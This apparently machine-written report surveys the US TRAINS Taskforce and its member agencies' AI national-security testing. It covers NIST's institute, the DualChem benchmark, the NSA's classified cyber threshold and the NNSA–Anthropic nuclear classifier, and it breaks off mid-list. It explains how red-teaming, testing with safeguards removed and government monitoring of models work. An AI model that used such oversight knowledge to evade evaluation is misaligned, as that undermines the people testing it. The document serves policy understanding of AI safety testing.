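# The member agencies of the TRAINS Taskforce and what each does in AI testing

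## The taskforce and the Commerce Department institute that chairs it

The TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security) Taskforce is a group of US government agencies that test advanced AI models for dangers to national security, such as help with cyberattacks or with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's agency for measurement and standards, announced the taskforce on 20 November 2024. A small institute inside NIST chairs it. The institute was called the AI Safety Institute (AISI) until June 2025, then the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until autumn 2026, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

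Little of the taskforce's own work is public. Most of what outsiders know about its members' testing comes from presidential memoranda assigning tasks to agencies and from results that agencies or their partners published separately. Neither proves that members worked through the taskforce, because an agency may be ordered to build a test and never show that it did, or may test models without involving the other members.

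This report uses four terms throughout. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Pre-deployment evaluation means testing a model before its developer releases it. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets testers compare models. Red-teaming means trying to make a system fail or produce harmful output, in order to find its weaknesses.

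### The founding members and their tasks

NIST announced the taskforce as the United States prepared to host the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists some of the fields the group would cover: nuclear and radiological dangers, chemical and biological dangers, cyberattacks, threats to critical infrastructure, and the use of AI in conventional warfare. The members agreed to develop new evaluation methods and benchmarks together, and to conduct joint risk assessments and red-teaming exercises. Each would contribute its own expertise, technical infrastructure and resources.

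President Biden's National Security Memorandum on AI (NSM-25), issued on 24 October 2024, divides the testing work among the members. NIST announced the taskforce four weeks later as a way of putting the memorandum into operation, but did not say which member would test for what. *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*, by the think tank CSIS, quotes a senior Biden administration official who called the memorandum "a formal charter for the AI Safety Institute".

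President Biden's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024) split the testing of frontier models roughly by secrecy. AISI would lead voluntary, unclassified testing before release, covering cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons, the ability of systems to act autonomously, and other risks. Agencies with secret knowledge would build classified tests in their own fields. Such a split makes sense because testers can grade a model's answer about weapon design only if they know the correct answer, which in the nuclear field is often secret. The memorandum excluded nuclear risk from AISI's role and gave the lead to the Energy Department.

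The table sets the founding members beside the testing tasks that Biden gave them.

| Department | Units in the founding group | Testing task under NSM-25 |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce | AISI, within NIST (chair) | Lead voluntary unclassified testing; act as the contact for developers |
| Defense | Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO); National Security Agency (NSA) | NSA: classified tests of help with cyberattacks. Department: advice on plans for chemical and biological tests |
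| Energy | The department and ten of its national laboratories | Nuclear and radiological tests; a pilot project for classified chemical and biological tests |
| Homeland Security | The department, including the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | Threat information and expertise for chemical and biological tests; CISA: application of AISI's guidance |
| Health and Human Services | National Institutes of Health (NIH) | No evaluation task; the department was to support AI tools for biosafety and biosecurity |

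Three rules tied these separate efforts to the institute. Any agency that tested an AI system for safety had to share the results with AISI within 30 days, subject to the protection of classified information. If AISI or another agency concluded that a model could do significant harm to public safety, AISI was responsible for telling the developer. AISI also had to send the President a report at least once a year, summing up its findings and judging whether the available testing methods were good enough.

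AISI's testing depended on companies' cooperation, since Biden gave it no power to demand a model. He also excluded AISI from the testing an agency does before it adopts an AI system for its own national security work, which remained that agency's responsibility.

### What NSPM-11 kept

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a new memorandum on AI in national security, NSPM-11. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) "rescinds and replaces" NSM-25 and its associated guidance, and keeps none of NSM-25's provisions on the institute. It does not mention the Commerce Department, the institute, the TRAINS Taskforce or the Department of Health and Human Services, and the Commerce Secretary is not among its addressees.

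Some testing across agencies does appear, under other leadership:

- The White House science and budget offices, with the Defense Department, the Energy Department, the director of national intelligence and the NSA, were to plan an "AI test range" for national security uses within 90 days.
- Defense, Energy, the director of national intelligence and the NSA were to form partnerships with willing AI companies within 120 days, to help secure their technology. Joint red-team exercises are one of the permitted activities.
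- Defense, acting through the NSA, and the director of national intelligence were to submit standard methods for testing and validating AI within the same 120 days, which ended on 3 October 2026.

The testing provisions also differ in purpose. Biden's dealt mainly with the harm that a publicly available model might do in the wrong hands, while Trump's deal mainly with whether the systems that soldiers and intelligence officers use are reliable and secure, and whether foreign actors can steal or copy American models. *Speed Over Caution* (2026), published in the online military publication *Small Wars Journal*, interprets the memorandum as a move from putting governance first to putting adoption first, and the testing provisions fit that interpretation.

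Trump also ordered a classified annex, which could contain testing tasks that outsiders cannot see. Under the published text, however, the institute lost the 30-day rule and its annual report to the President. It remained the companies' first contact in government because by then that role also rested on an instruction from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Similarly, the taskforce no longer had a presidential memorandum directing its members to report to its chair, but it still had NIST's announcement and a chair willing to convene it.

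### How a model passes through the process

Lutnick re-established AISI as CAISI in June 2025. The institute's fullest public account of how the taskforce fits into its testing is in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, from 5 May 2026. The account is short, but readers can use it to follow a model through the testing.

The process begins with an agreement between the institute and the developer. Anthropic and OpenAI had such partnerships from 2024. The May announcement added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The older partnerships continued on new terms. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that they were "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs" (memoranda of understanding). According to NIST, the institute renegotiated them to match Lutnick's directives and the administration's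 AI Action Plan.

The developer then gives the institute access to the model, often before release. Commercial models have safeguards, meaning training and filters that make them refuse or block harmful requests, but NIST says developers "frequently" supply a version with these reduced or removed. If a model refuses to write an attack program, the tester learns that the safeguard worked that time, but not whether the model could have written the program. The model's ability matters more for national security, because users find ways around safeguards and thieves might steal the model.

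Evaluators from across government "may participate" in the testing, and they regularly give feedback through the taskforce, which NIST describes as a group of interagency experts that CAISI convenes. A nuclear weapons specialist, for example, can assess answers that the institute's own staff could not judge. The agreements allow testing in classified environments when the questions or the correct answers are secret. The government can then share what it learns with the developer, who decides whether to make what NIST calls "voluntary product improvements".

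As far as NIST has described the role, the institute chairs the taskforce by getting models from the companies it has agreements with and bringing in experts from the member agencies, which hold most of the secret knowledge.

NIST reported in May 2026 that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on state-of-the-art models that remained unreleased. NIST has not said how many involved another agency, and "may participate" leaves open that some involved none. In a note added to the founding announcement on 4 May 2026, NIST wrote that the taskforce "includes participants from more than 10 agencies". The note does not name the new members or explain how NIST counts agencies, so the size of the growth is uncertain. The 2024 announcement opened with six names (Commerce, Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, NSA and NIH). If NIST still counts that way, at least five agencies have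 joined. If each national laboratory is counted separately, the taskforce already had more than ten members when it was founded.

### DualChem, a test the institute helped to build

In 2024 the members promised, among other things, to develop new benchmarks. The clearest public example involving the institute is DualChem, which Scale AI, a company that builds data and tests for AI developers and governments, released on 28 October 2026. DualChem is the first benchmark to come out of the research agreement that Scale signed with the institute in February 2025.

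DualChem covers dual-use chemistry, meaning knowledge that serves ordinary research but could also help someone make a weapon. Earlier benchmarks mostly tested whether models refused plainly harmful requests. DualChem has 600 questions whose purpose is ambiguous, on topics including molecular design, synthesis procedures and information handling. Experts selected the questions, and evaluators with doctorate-level training reviewed them. Scale keeps them private because a model trained on them would score well without being able to do the chemistry.

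Scale ran roughly 30 frontier models on the test, as Madison Alder reported in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Models typically answered about 50% of the questions correctly, and the best reached about 67%. Their judgments of how serious a dual-use question was differed significantly from the experts'. When a model recognised a question as potentially dual-use, it usually answered anyway.

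That last finding is not necessarily as bad as it sounds. Most people who ask how to synthesise a compound have a legitimate reason, and a model that refused every dual-use question would be useless to chemists. A related result is more worrying. Madhu Sehwag, who led the research at Scale, expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, and to answer more often in the opposite case, but they did not. Recognising the risk seems to have had little influence on whether they answered.

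The accuracy scores are harder to interpret. They measure what a model knows, but Scale was more interested in uplift, which is how much more a person can do with a model's help than without it. A model can answer two thirds of the questions correctly and still give a novice little practical help if the hard part is the laboratory work, and a model with a lower score can still do real damage.

It is unclear whether the taskforce worked on DualChem. The government chose chemistry as the subject, according to Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy. *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) credits CAISI and "U.S. Government subject-matter experts" with shaping the scope and the categories of questions. Those experts may well have come from member agencies, but the paper does not name their agencies or mention the taskforce. DualChem is therefore evidence of what the taskforce's chair does with a contractor's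 help. Scale also has a commercial interest in the kind of cooperation it describes. Fenkell told FedScoop that the company could build such tests "over and over again" in other fields.

### The halt to publication

The institute stopped publishing most of its evaluations in the summer of 2026. On 9 June, four days after Trump signed NSPM-11, Amrith Ramkumar of *The Wall Street Journal* cited unnamed sources in reporting that administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarizes his report. The pause was to last while the administration implemented Executive Order 14409, which had created a classified test of models' cyber capabilities a week earlier. Worry was growing that advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, could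 help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons.

The *Journal*'s sources expected CAISI to keep testing models internally and working with other agencies. If they were right, the halt did not have to interrupt the taskforce. It did remove outsiders' means of following the work. Some officials also complained that the executive order gave a new group a job CAISI was already doing.

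Members of Congress from both parties objected. In a letter dated 26 June, the Republican senator Ted Budd asked Cairncross and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, to let the institute publish "to the extent possible" and work alongside the NSA (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). In August the Democratic representative Ro Khanna (2026) asked Lutnick to justify the blocking of the reports and to explain why CAISI had removed documentation about its testing agreements with companies.

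The halt was only partial. On 23 July the institute and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, released NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which covers a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In one test the models tried to turn 41 known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser into working attacks. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice on the target. The most capable models reached it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. In another test the models attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the strongest US models, and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The testers pointed out that the network had no active defenders, so these results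 overstate what a model would manage against a well-protected company. They tested the US models with safeguards disabled, as in the process that NIST had described in May.

The institutes tested this Chinese model openly, after its release and with a foreign partner. The halt seems to have affected reports of this kind less than reports on American models, though Khanna complained that the institute had also stopped publishing on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. In early November the Associated Press still described the institute as having stopped publishing its research.

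### The chair in late 2026

The institute took its third name around the beginning of October. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI, and NIST's topic page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), also uses the term. NIST last edited that page on 30 September 2026.

The institute has no permanent director. In April the administration removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started. His successor, Chris Fall, left in July after three months. Khanna describes Fall's departure as a resignation in one passage of his letter and cites reports of an ouster in another. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, has been acting head since. The institute's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's, as Garance Burke of the Associated Press reported on 8 November in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). That has to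 pay for chairing the taskforce and for testing under agreements with at least five of the largest AI developers.

Two former officials told Burke that the administration had recently asked CAISSI officials to report informally to a White House office. Reuters' earlier *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing the news site *The Information*, reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House to report to Kratsios and Cairncross. Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the institute six months before. Both accounts rely on anonymous sources, and neither establishes that the three officials have moved.

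In early October, after Trump met with the heads of the largest AI companies, he announced that the White House would also have its own body, the "Super Intelligence Force" (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. It will consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, infrastructure operators and AI companies, according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

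Critics of the new reporting line fear that the White House could soften or suppress findings to suit the AI industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told Burke that the hope is for nonpartisan or bipartisan experts to do this work. Others think officials who work close to the President may get the institute more attention and perhaps more money.

So far, more evidence supports the fear. Cairncross, one of the two men to whom the officials would report, had already helped to stop the institute's publications, while no increase in its budget had appeared by November. But the hope has some basis too. The Commerce Department cannot give orders to the NSA or the Energy Department, and since June 2026 it has not been able to cite NSM-25 when it wants their test results. Officials backed by the White House might get those results more easily than a ten-million-dollar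 office at NIST could.

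## The Defense Department's AI office and the NSA's AI Security Center

The taskforce's founding list includes two Defense Department bodies. CDAO, the department's AI office, brings AI into use across the military. The NSA intercepts foreign communications and helps protect the government's most sensitive networks. The list does not include the NSA's AI Security Center, which Biden ordered to test whether models could help with cyberattacks, so the center presumably takes part through the NSA. Since the taskforce was founded, the NSA has gained the authority to make the final decision on which models the government treats as dangerous because of their cyberattack abilities, and CDAO has changed its name, its place in the department and much of its website.

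### CDAO, now the Super Intelligence Office

CDAO dates to a 2021 memo that made its head the department's senior official for data, AI and digital tools, reporting directly to the deputy secretary of defense. Kathleen Hicks, then the deputy secretary, said the arrangement was meant to produce an "empowered" office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)*. In August 2025 the department moved the office one level further from the top by having it report to the under secretary for research and engineering. CDAO (2025) presented the move as a way to adopt commercial AI faster.

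On 13 November 2026 the department renamed CDAO the Super Intelligence Office, after Trump ordered all agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of AI. Vincent (2026) reported in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that by late November the leadership page on the office's redesigned website listed only two people: Cameron Stanley, who runs the office, and Andy Mapes, the principal deputy. Pentagon spokespersons would not confirm who directs the Maven Smart System, the military's main AI software for command and intelligence. An anonymous source said that several other senior posts were empty. Outsiders therefore have little chance of learning who handles testing at the office or who represents it on the taskforce.

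CDAO is an obvious candidate to cover the use of AI in conventional warfare, one of the taskforce's fields. CDAO's *AI Rapid Capabilities Cell* lists the military uses the office has explored, including command and control, operational planning, logistics, weapons development and uncrewed systems. To test whether a model would help a foreign army plan an offensive, someone has to judge whether the model's plan is good and whether it is better than what that army could already produce. CDAO has people who work on military AI tools every day.

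Its best-documented testing is in a different field, military medicine. In January 2025 the department announced the results of a red-teaming exercise that a nonprofit, Humane Intelligence, had run for CDAO. More than 200 military clinicians and health analysts volunteered to compare three popular language models on summarizing clinical notes and giving medical advice as a chatbot. They wrote prompts that imitated real situations but used fictional patients. The organisers hid the models' identities to prevent bias, and the department did not reveal them afterwards.

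DefenseScoop's *Via genAI pilot, CDAO exposes 'biases'* reports that the volunteers found more than 800 possible vulnerabilities and biases, some related to demographics. Officials shared little beyond that total, so it is hard to say how serious the problems were or whether one model did better than the others. The department planned to turn the results into benchmark datasets for judging future vendors' products. CDAO was also writing a playbook for other parts of the department to run their own exercises. CDAO had already held an exercise with a financial bounty in spring 2024, according to OrangeSlices AI's *CDAO Sponsors Crowdsourced AI Assurance Pilot in the Context of Military Medicine*.

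Neither account connects this work to the taskforce. The volunteers were looking for ways a model might harm the military's own patients, while the taskforce is concerned with how a model might help an enemy. Officials mentioned NSM-25, but only its rules for agencies' own use of AI. They were also considering further exercises with "other federal partners", which could in principle include taskforce members.

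The results of one-off exercises of this kind go out of date with the next generation of models. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* urges CDAO to set up a permanent benchmarking programme instead, with safety thresholds for purchases, a shared repository of benchmarks and red-teaming before deployment.

The office's latest description of itself emphasises deployment. Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026), a summary of the department's announcement, describes the office's job as putting AI tools "in the hands of warfighters at speed and scale" and does not mention testing. This omission is weak evidence that testing has declined, because a press release about a new name and logo would be unlikely to list test programmes. But the summary gives no sign that the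 office has taken a larger role in assessing the dangers of frontier models.

### The AI Security Center

General Paul Nakasone, then director of the NSA, announced the AI Security Center in September 2023 to bring together the agency's work on securing AI. Its early public work was advice on protecting AI systems from attackers. In April 2024 it issued guidance, with CISA, the FBI and agencies in four allied countries, on how organisations can safely run AI systems built by others. One recommendation is to protect a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work. Guidance from May 2025 covers the data that go into AI systems, which an attacker might corrupt.

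NSM-25 gave the center 120 days, until 21 February 2025, to develop the ability to run rapid, systematic and classified tests of models' offensive cyber capabilities. The Decoder lists a similar deadline for nuclear testing of models at the Energy Department. To test rapidly and systematically, the center needed a standing set of tests that it could run on each new model. A few skilled hackers can form a good opinion of one model after weeks with it, but developers release new models every few months, and the hackers' opinions of two models may not be comparable.

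It is unclear whether the center met the deadline. The NSA could easily have built such a test without announcing it. In June 2026, more than 15 months after the deadline, Trump told the NSA and two other agencies to "develop and maintain" a classified benchmarking process for cyber capabilities. The agencies may have been starting from scratch or extending something the center had already built.

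NSPM-11, which Trump signed three days after that order, returned the center to its original work. The NSA is to act through the center in the memorandum's security partnerships with AI companies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The partnerships also cover data center security and can include information sharing and technical support. This work mainly aims to keep attackers out of AI companies. Testing what models can do for attackers now falls under the June order, which assigns its tasks to the NSA's director and does not mention the center.

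### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

The order is the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Most of it concerns the defense of computer systems. Section 3 sets up the testing of frontier models, in this sequence:

1. Three officials build the test: the Treasury Secretary, the Defense Secretary acting through the NSA director, and the Homeland Security Secretary acting through the director of CISA. They had 60 days, until 1 August 2026, to develop a classified benchmarking process and set a threshold.
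2. They consult three others, who do not share responsibility for the result: the White House chief of staff (through the National Cyber Director), the President's science adviser, and the Commerce Secretary (through the director of NIST). They coordinate with other agencies "as appropriate".
3. The NSA director decides whether a model is above the threshold, which makes it a "covered frontier model". The director first consults the National Cyber Director, the science adviser, the head of CISA and, as appropriate, others from the Defense Department. This second list leaves out NIST.
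4. The government shares its assessments with developers and researchers, again "as appropriate".
5. Developers can ask the government whether a model they are working on qualifies. If it does, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", and help to choose those partners.

Under the order, the 30-day period ends when the developer gives the model to its trusted partners. This may happen much earlier than public release, which some news reports describe as the end of the period. Anthropic, for example, shared a preview of its Mythos model with about 150 organisations and experts in cyber defense while holding back general publication. Under the order, the government could have had its 30 days before Anthropic shared that preview.

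An earlier draft of the order proposed 90 days. Trump rejected that version in May, hours before the planned signing, saying he did not want to get in the way of the US lead over China. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* quotes White House adviser David Sacks, who called the change "a game changer" because companies could take part without delaying their releases. The change also gives testers less time. Theo Bearman of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, points out in *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI*, a collection by Rosen and O'Brien, that independent evaluators have already struggled to reach firm conclusions in the time companies gave them. The order also does not specify what developers should do if the tests go badly.

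Section 3 ends by providing that nothing in it authorizes a mandatory licence, clearance or permit for developing or releasing a model, so a company that declines to take part does not break the order. This protection limits only what officials can do under section 3, and section 5 preserves agencies' powers under other laws. In the same month, the administration used export controls to force Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off the market until the company had strengthened their security.

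The order nearly reverses the roles in the taskforce, where the Commerce Department institute is the chair and the NSA is one of the members it calls on. Under the order, the NSA director makes the decision, and the Commerce Department has a right to be heard on the design of the test but not on individual models. The order does not mention the institute or the taskforce, but it leaves the institute's agreements with developers in place. The phrase "other agencies, as appropriate" could include the taskforce's members, though there is no public sign that the builders of the benchmark have used the group.

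The order also covers fewer risks than the taskforce, because a model qualifies only through its cyber capabilities. A model that could help someone make a nerve agent but was poor at hacking would not qualify. Bearman wants the government to also consider chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities and the ability to speed up AI research. Joe O'Brien, also of IAPS, worries about models that companies use internally and never release. The 30-day period counts back from a planned release, so it might never begin for those models.

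### The unpublished framework

On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the administration had finished the voluntary framework but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). The benchmarks and thresholds are classified, and the White House decided not to publish the rest of the framework even though, as The Next Web reported, the framework itself is unclassified. Only companies in the process would see the details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Staff from Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies went to Washington on 4 August to discuss it, according to Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions*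 (2026) called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system.

The White House told developers in August that the programme would not include open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. This is a large gap, because testing before release would be especially valuable for these models. The NSA can download such a model after its release, but by then the developer cannot take it back, and users can strip out its safeguards.

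Evidence that the NSA was examining unreleased models at all took longer to appear. "We want access to all the models", its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said on 27 August, but he did not name any companies or say whether any had handed over a model before release. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) points out that "access" could mean several things. The NSA might use a model through the company's own service, run a copy on government computers, or receive it for security testing.

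On 6 December, *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and sometimes slows them down. The article says the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models", but does not name the models or its sources for this, or say whether the companies had submitted the models under the framework. If the report is right, taking part is less voluntary in practice than the order states.

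The same article describes an intervention that goes beyond section 3. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and the institute (then still CAISI) that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The administration asked them to pause that work, and it is unclear whether all did. The companies told CAISI as well as the NSA, which suggests that they still considered the taskforce's chair worth talking to, even on a subject central to the NSA's expertise.

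### The dispute over the NSA's double role

Under the order, the NSA helps write the standard and then decides which models meet it. Mingyan Liu objects to this combination in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), because when one agency does both jobs in secret, outside experts cannot catch its mistakes. The NSA could keep making decisions with a benchmark that contains a flawed question or misses a new kind of attack.

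Others object to the lack of accountability. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, notes that the order does not require even an unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes. Small companies and academics cannot find out where the threshold lies or whether the NSA applies it consistently. Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, complains that developers can decline the programme but not the label.

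The NSA also has its own interest in these models. *The New York Times* reported, according to Defense One, that the agency has been using versions of Mythos experimentally to test the defenses of US military networks and to see how well the model finds weaknesses in those of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. An agency that wants a model for its own operations may be tempted to keep it from others or to be lenient with its supplier. There is no public evidence that the NSA has done either, but secrecy would make it hard to find out.

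There are still good reasons to give the agency the job. Few other parts of the government know as much about breaking into computers, and VandeHei even calls it the only federal agency capable of red-teaming the top models. It also makes sense to keep the test questions secret, since Hickok accepts that publishing them would help adversaries work out which attacks the government can detect. That argument may also apply to the threshold, but it is much weaker for the framework, which is unclassified and sets out how companies and the government deal with each other.

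Liu's remedy is to bring in outside assessors from federally funded research and development centers. These centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, are nonprofit or university-run organisations that work for the government under long-term agreements. They already have secure facilities and technical staff, and do not depend on money from AI developers. Government agencies would still make the final decision. Liu also wants NIST to publish criteria for choosing trusted partners, in consultation with the NSA and CISA. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* (2026), Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the NSA, proposes a related role for such a center or a national laboratory. It would help the AI industry's planned self-regulatory body decide what to measure, but would not check the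 NSA's work.

Liu acknowledges that an additional assessor takes time and money. Both are limited, since the government has at most 30 days with a model and the order relies on existing budgets. Bearman instead expects outside evaluators to ease the strain, because they could take on part of a workload that the government may be unable to manage alone.

The order already contains some checks. The NSA director has to consult CISA, which has its own cyber specialists, and two White House officials. But they all work for the President, and the director can ignore their advice. Sharing assessments with developers is probably a better check, because a company knows its model well and can compare the NSA's result with its own. But the government shares results only when it sees fit, and the order provides no appeal. Companies also have much more reason to dispute a label they consider wrong than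 to speak up when the NSA overlooks a dangerous capability.

Voluntary participation has the same limitation. It reduces the harm a mistaken label does to a developer, at least if the administration does not use its other powers, but it does not protect the public when a dangerous model passes a faulty benchmark. The order therefore addresses Koopman's complaint better than Liu's.

Outside assessors with clearances could look for the mistakes that developers have no reason to report. They would be independent of the AI companies but not of the government, because the Defense Department pays for much of their work and the NSA sponsors one of the centers that Liu suggests, at the Institute for Defense Analyses. Their findings would have more influence if they also went to the intelligence committees of Congress, whose members can read classified material, but the order does not require anyone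 to send them there.

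## The Energy Department and its national laboratories

Because of its knowledge of nuclear weapons, Biden put the Energy Department in charge of testing AI models for nuclear risk and for radiological risk, meaning the spread of radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. Testers can't try out a model's advice on building a nuclear weapon, the way the NSA can run a model's attack program against a spare computer, so they need the correct answers, which are often secret. The department knows many of them because one of its branches, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), maintains the country's nuclear weapons, and NNSA's laboratories design them.

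### What a company can test alone

Developers can do some of this work without the government. Amazon hired a private contractor, Nemesys Insights, to test its Nova models, according to *The Amazon Nova Family of Models* (2025). The contractor first did red-teaming on how non-state actors might obtain or use illicit radioactive and nuclear material. It then evaluated the models' responses to prompts and ran uplift studies.

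Questions about the inside of a weapon are harder because a company employee without a security clearance cannot tell whether a model's answer is a confident mistake or a real secret. An expert with a clearance could tell, but may not be free to say, because confirming the answer would reveal the secret. The output itself can also be a legal problem, since the government has long read the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 as restricting information about weapon design no matter who produces it. *AI and Nuclear Security Governance* (2025), from the Vienna disarmament research centre VCDNP, suggests that the need for nuclear expertise and classified information may explain why the AI community has discussed nuclear weapons less than biological and chemical ones.

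The Commerce Department's institute would face the same obstacles. Jill Hruby, who then led NNSA, argued that the Energy Department combines science with national security work in a way no other federal agency does (Department of Energy, *DOE and NNSA Advance Historic Effort to Harness AI National Security Mission*, 2024).

How much a model could add to nuclear danger is uncertain. *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic and OpenAI, argues that physical barriers and mature security systems reduce the risk in ways that have no equivalent in biology or cybersecurity. AI developers have an interest in that conclusion, but the basic point is sound, because a chatbot cannot supply plutonium. Advice might matter more to a government that already has the material, or to thieves. The Forum itself notes that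 protecting nuclear sites depends partly on keeping attackers from learning how particular sites are secured.

### The task and its deadlines

Under NSM-25, the department was to work mainly through NNSA, in close coordination with AISI and the NSA. The White House text sets these deadlines:

| Deadline | Task |
|---|---|
| 21 February 2025 | Seek to develop the ability to test models rapidly and systematically for nuclear and radiological risk |
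| 22 April 2025 | Complete initial evaluations of a frontier model, within 30 days of NNSA receiving it |
| 21 July 2025 | Set up a pilot project able to run classified chemical and biological tests |
| 21 July 2025, then every year | Send the President the findings, any corrective action needed, and a judgment of the testing methods |

NNSA was to have computers for classified and unclassified tests, and access to secret weapons data and threat information. It was to build automated evaluations and update them regularly, which would let it compare one model with the next. It also had to build an interface for human red-teamers, who can follow up on suspicious answers instead of keeping to a fixed set of questions.

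The remaining need was a quick and secure way, both technical and legal, to move models into these facilities. Testers cannot type secret questions into a company's website, so the model has to be moved to where the secret information is kept. Companies want assurance that nobody will steal the models they hand over. Biden wanted the arrangements to cover the government's own models, companies' private models and open-weight models. NNSA was to test models largely as they came and, where appropriate, after further training that might make them more capable. Testing after further training gives a better idea of what a determined adversary could get out of a stolen or downloaded model.

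No public source confirms that the department met any of these deadlines. NNSA was already doing part of what Biden asked for, because it had been red-teaming one company's models in a top secret environment since April 2024. It is not known whether NNSA also built the automated evaluations. The yearly assessments would probably have been classified, so their absence from the public record is only weak evidence that the department never wrote them.

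The deadlines lapsed when Trump rescinded NSM-25 in June 2026. Unless the classified annex to NSPM-11 contains a nuclear task, NNSA's testing of commercial models now seems to depend on its own priorities and its agreements with companies.

### The ten laboratories

The department has 17 national laboratories. Its copy of the NIST announcement lists the ten that joined the taskforce: Argonne, Brookhaven, Idaho, Lawrence Berkeley, Lawrence Livermore, Los Alamos, Oak Ridge, Pacific Northwest, Sandia and Savannah River. Livermore, Los Alamos and Sandia are NNSA's weapons laboratories.

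In *PNNL Joins the Testing Risks of AI for National Security Taskforce*, Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL, 2024) named two representatives: Jessica Baweja, an applied research psychologist, and Nathan Hodas, who leads the laboratory's investment in generative AI. Baweja expected the taskforce to evaluate models before release and determine whether people could use them for harmful activities. Hodas wanted to explore new models' strengths and weaknesses to work out which safeguards they might need.

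Neither description mentions nuclear weapons. A psychologist is still a sensible choice, because how dangerous a model is depends on what people manage to do with it. PNNL made its statement five weeks after the taskforce began, so it describes intentions rather than results. The announcement gives only the names of the other nine laboratories. Livermore, for example, could offer weapons designers but may not have sent any.

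### NNSA's tests of Claude

The best-known test of a commercial model for nuclear risks began in April 2024, seven months before the taskforce existed. NNSA red-teamed Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet to see whether people could use it to help develop nuclear weapons, and later moved on to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The pilot was due to run until February 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). Anthropic believed that nobody had used a frontier model in a top secret environment before.

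Anthropic did not disclose the findings, citing their sensitivity, but told Axios that it planned to share them with scientific laboratories and other organisations. Outsiders therefore do not know what NNSA asked, how often Claude gave a dangerous answer, or whether the newer model was worse. Wendin Smith, an NNSA official, defended the agency's role by saying its expertise was "uniquely situated to support this type of evaluation". That expertise is a good reason for NNSA to do the testing, but it does not help outsiders judge how well the testing was done.

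The work ran through a direct partnership between Anthropic and NNSA. The taskforce's chair may still have learned the results through NSM-25's 30-day rule.

### A classifier built from shareable criteria

After a year of red-teaming, NNSA and Anthropic built a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, to separate conversations about developing nuclear weapons from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic announced it on 21 August 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025).

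Both sides had information they could not hand over. NNSA had to protect secrets, and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations. As Anthropic describes it, they got around this in four steps:

1. NNSA drew on its red-teaming to write a list of warning signs, at a classification level that allowed it to share the list with Anthropic's staff.
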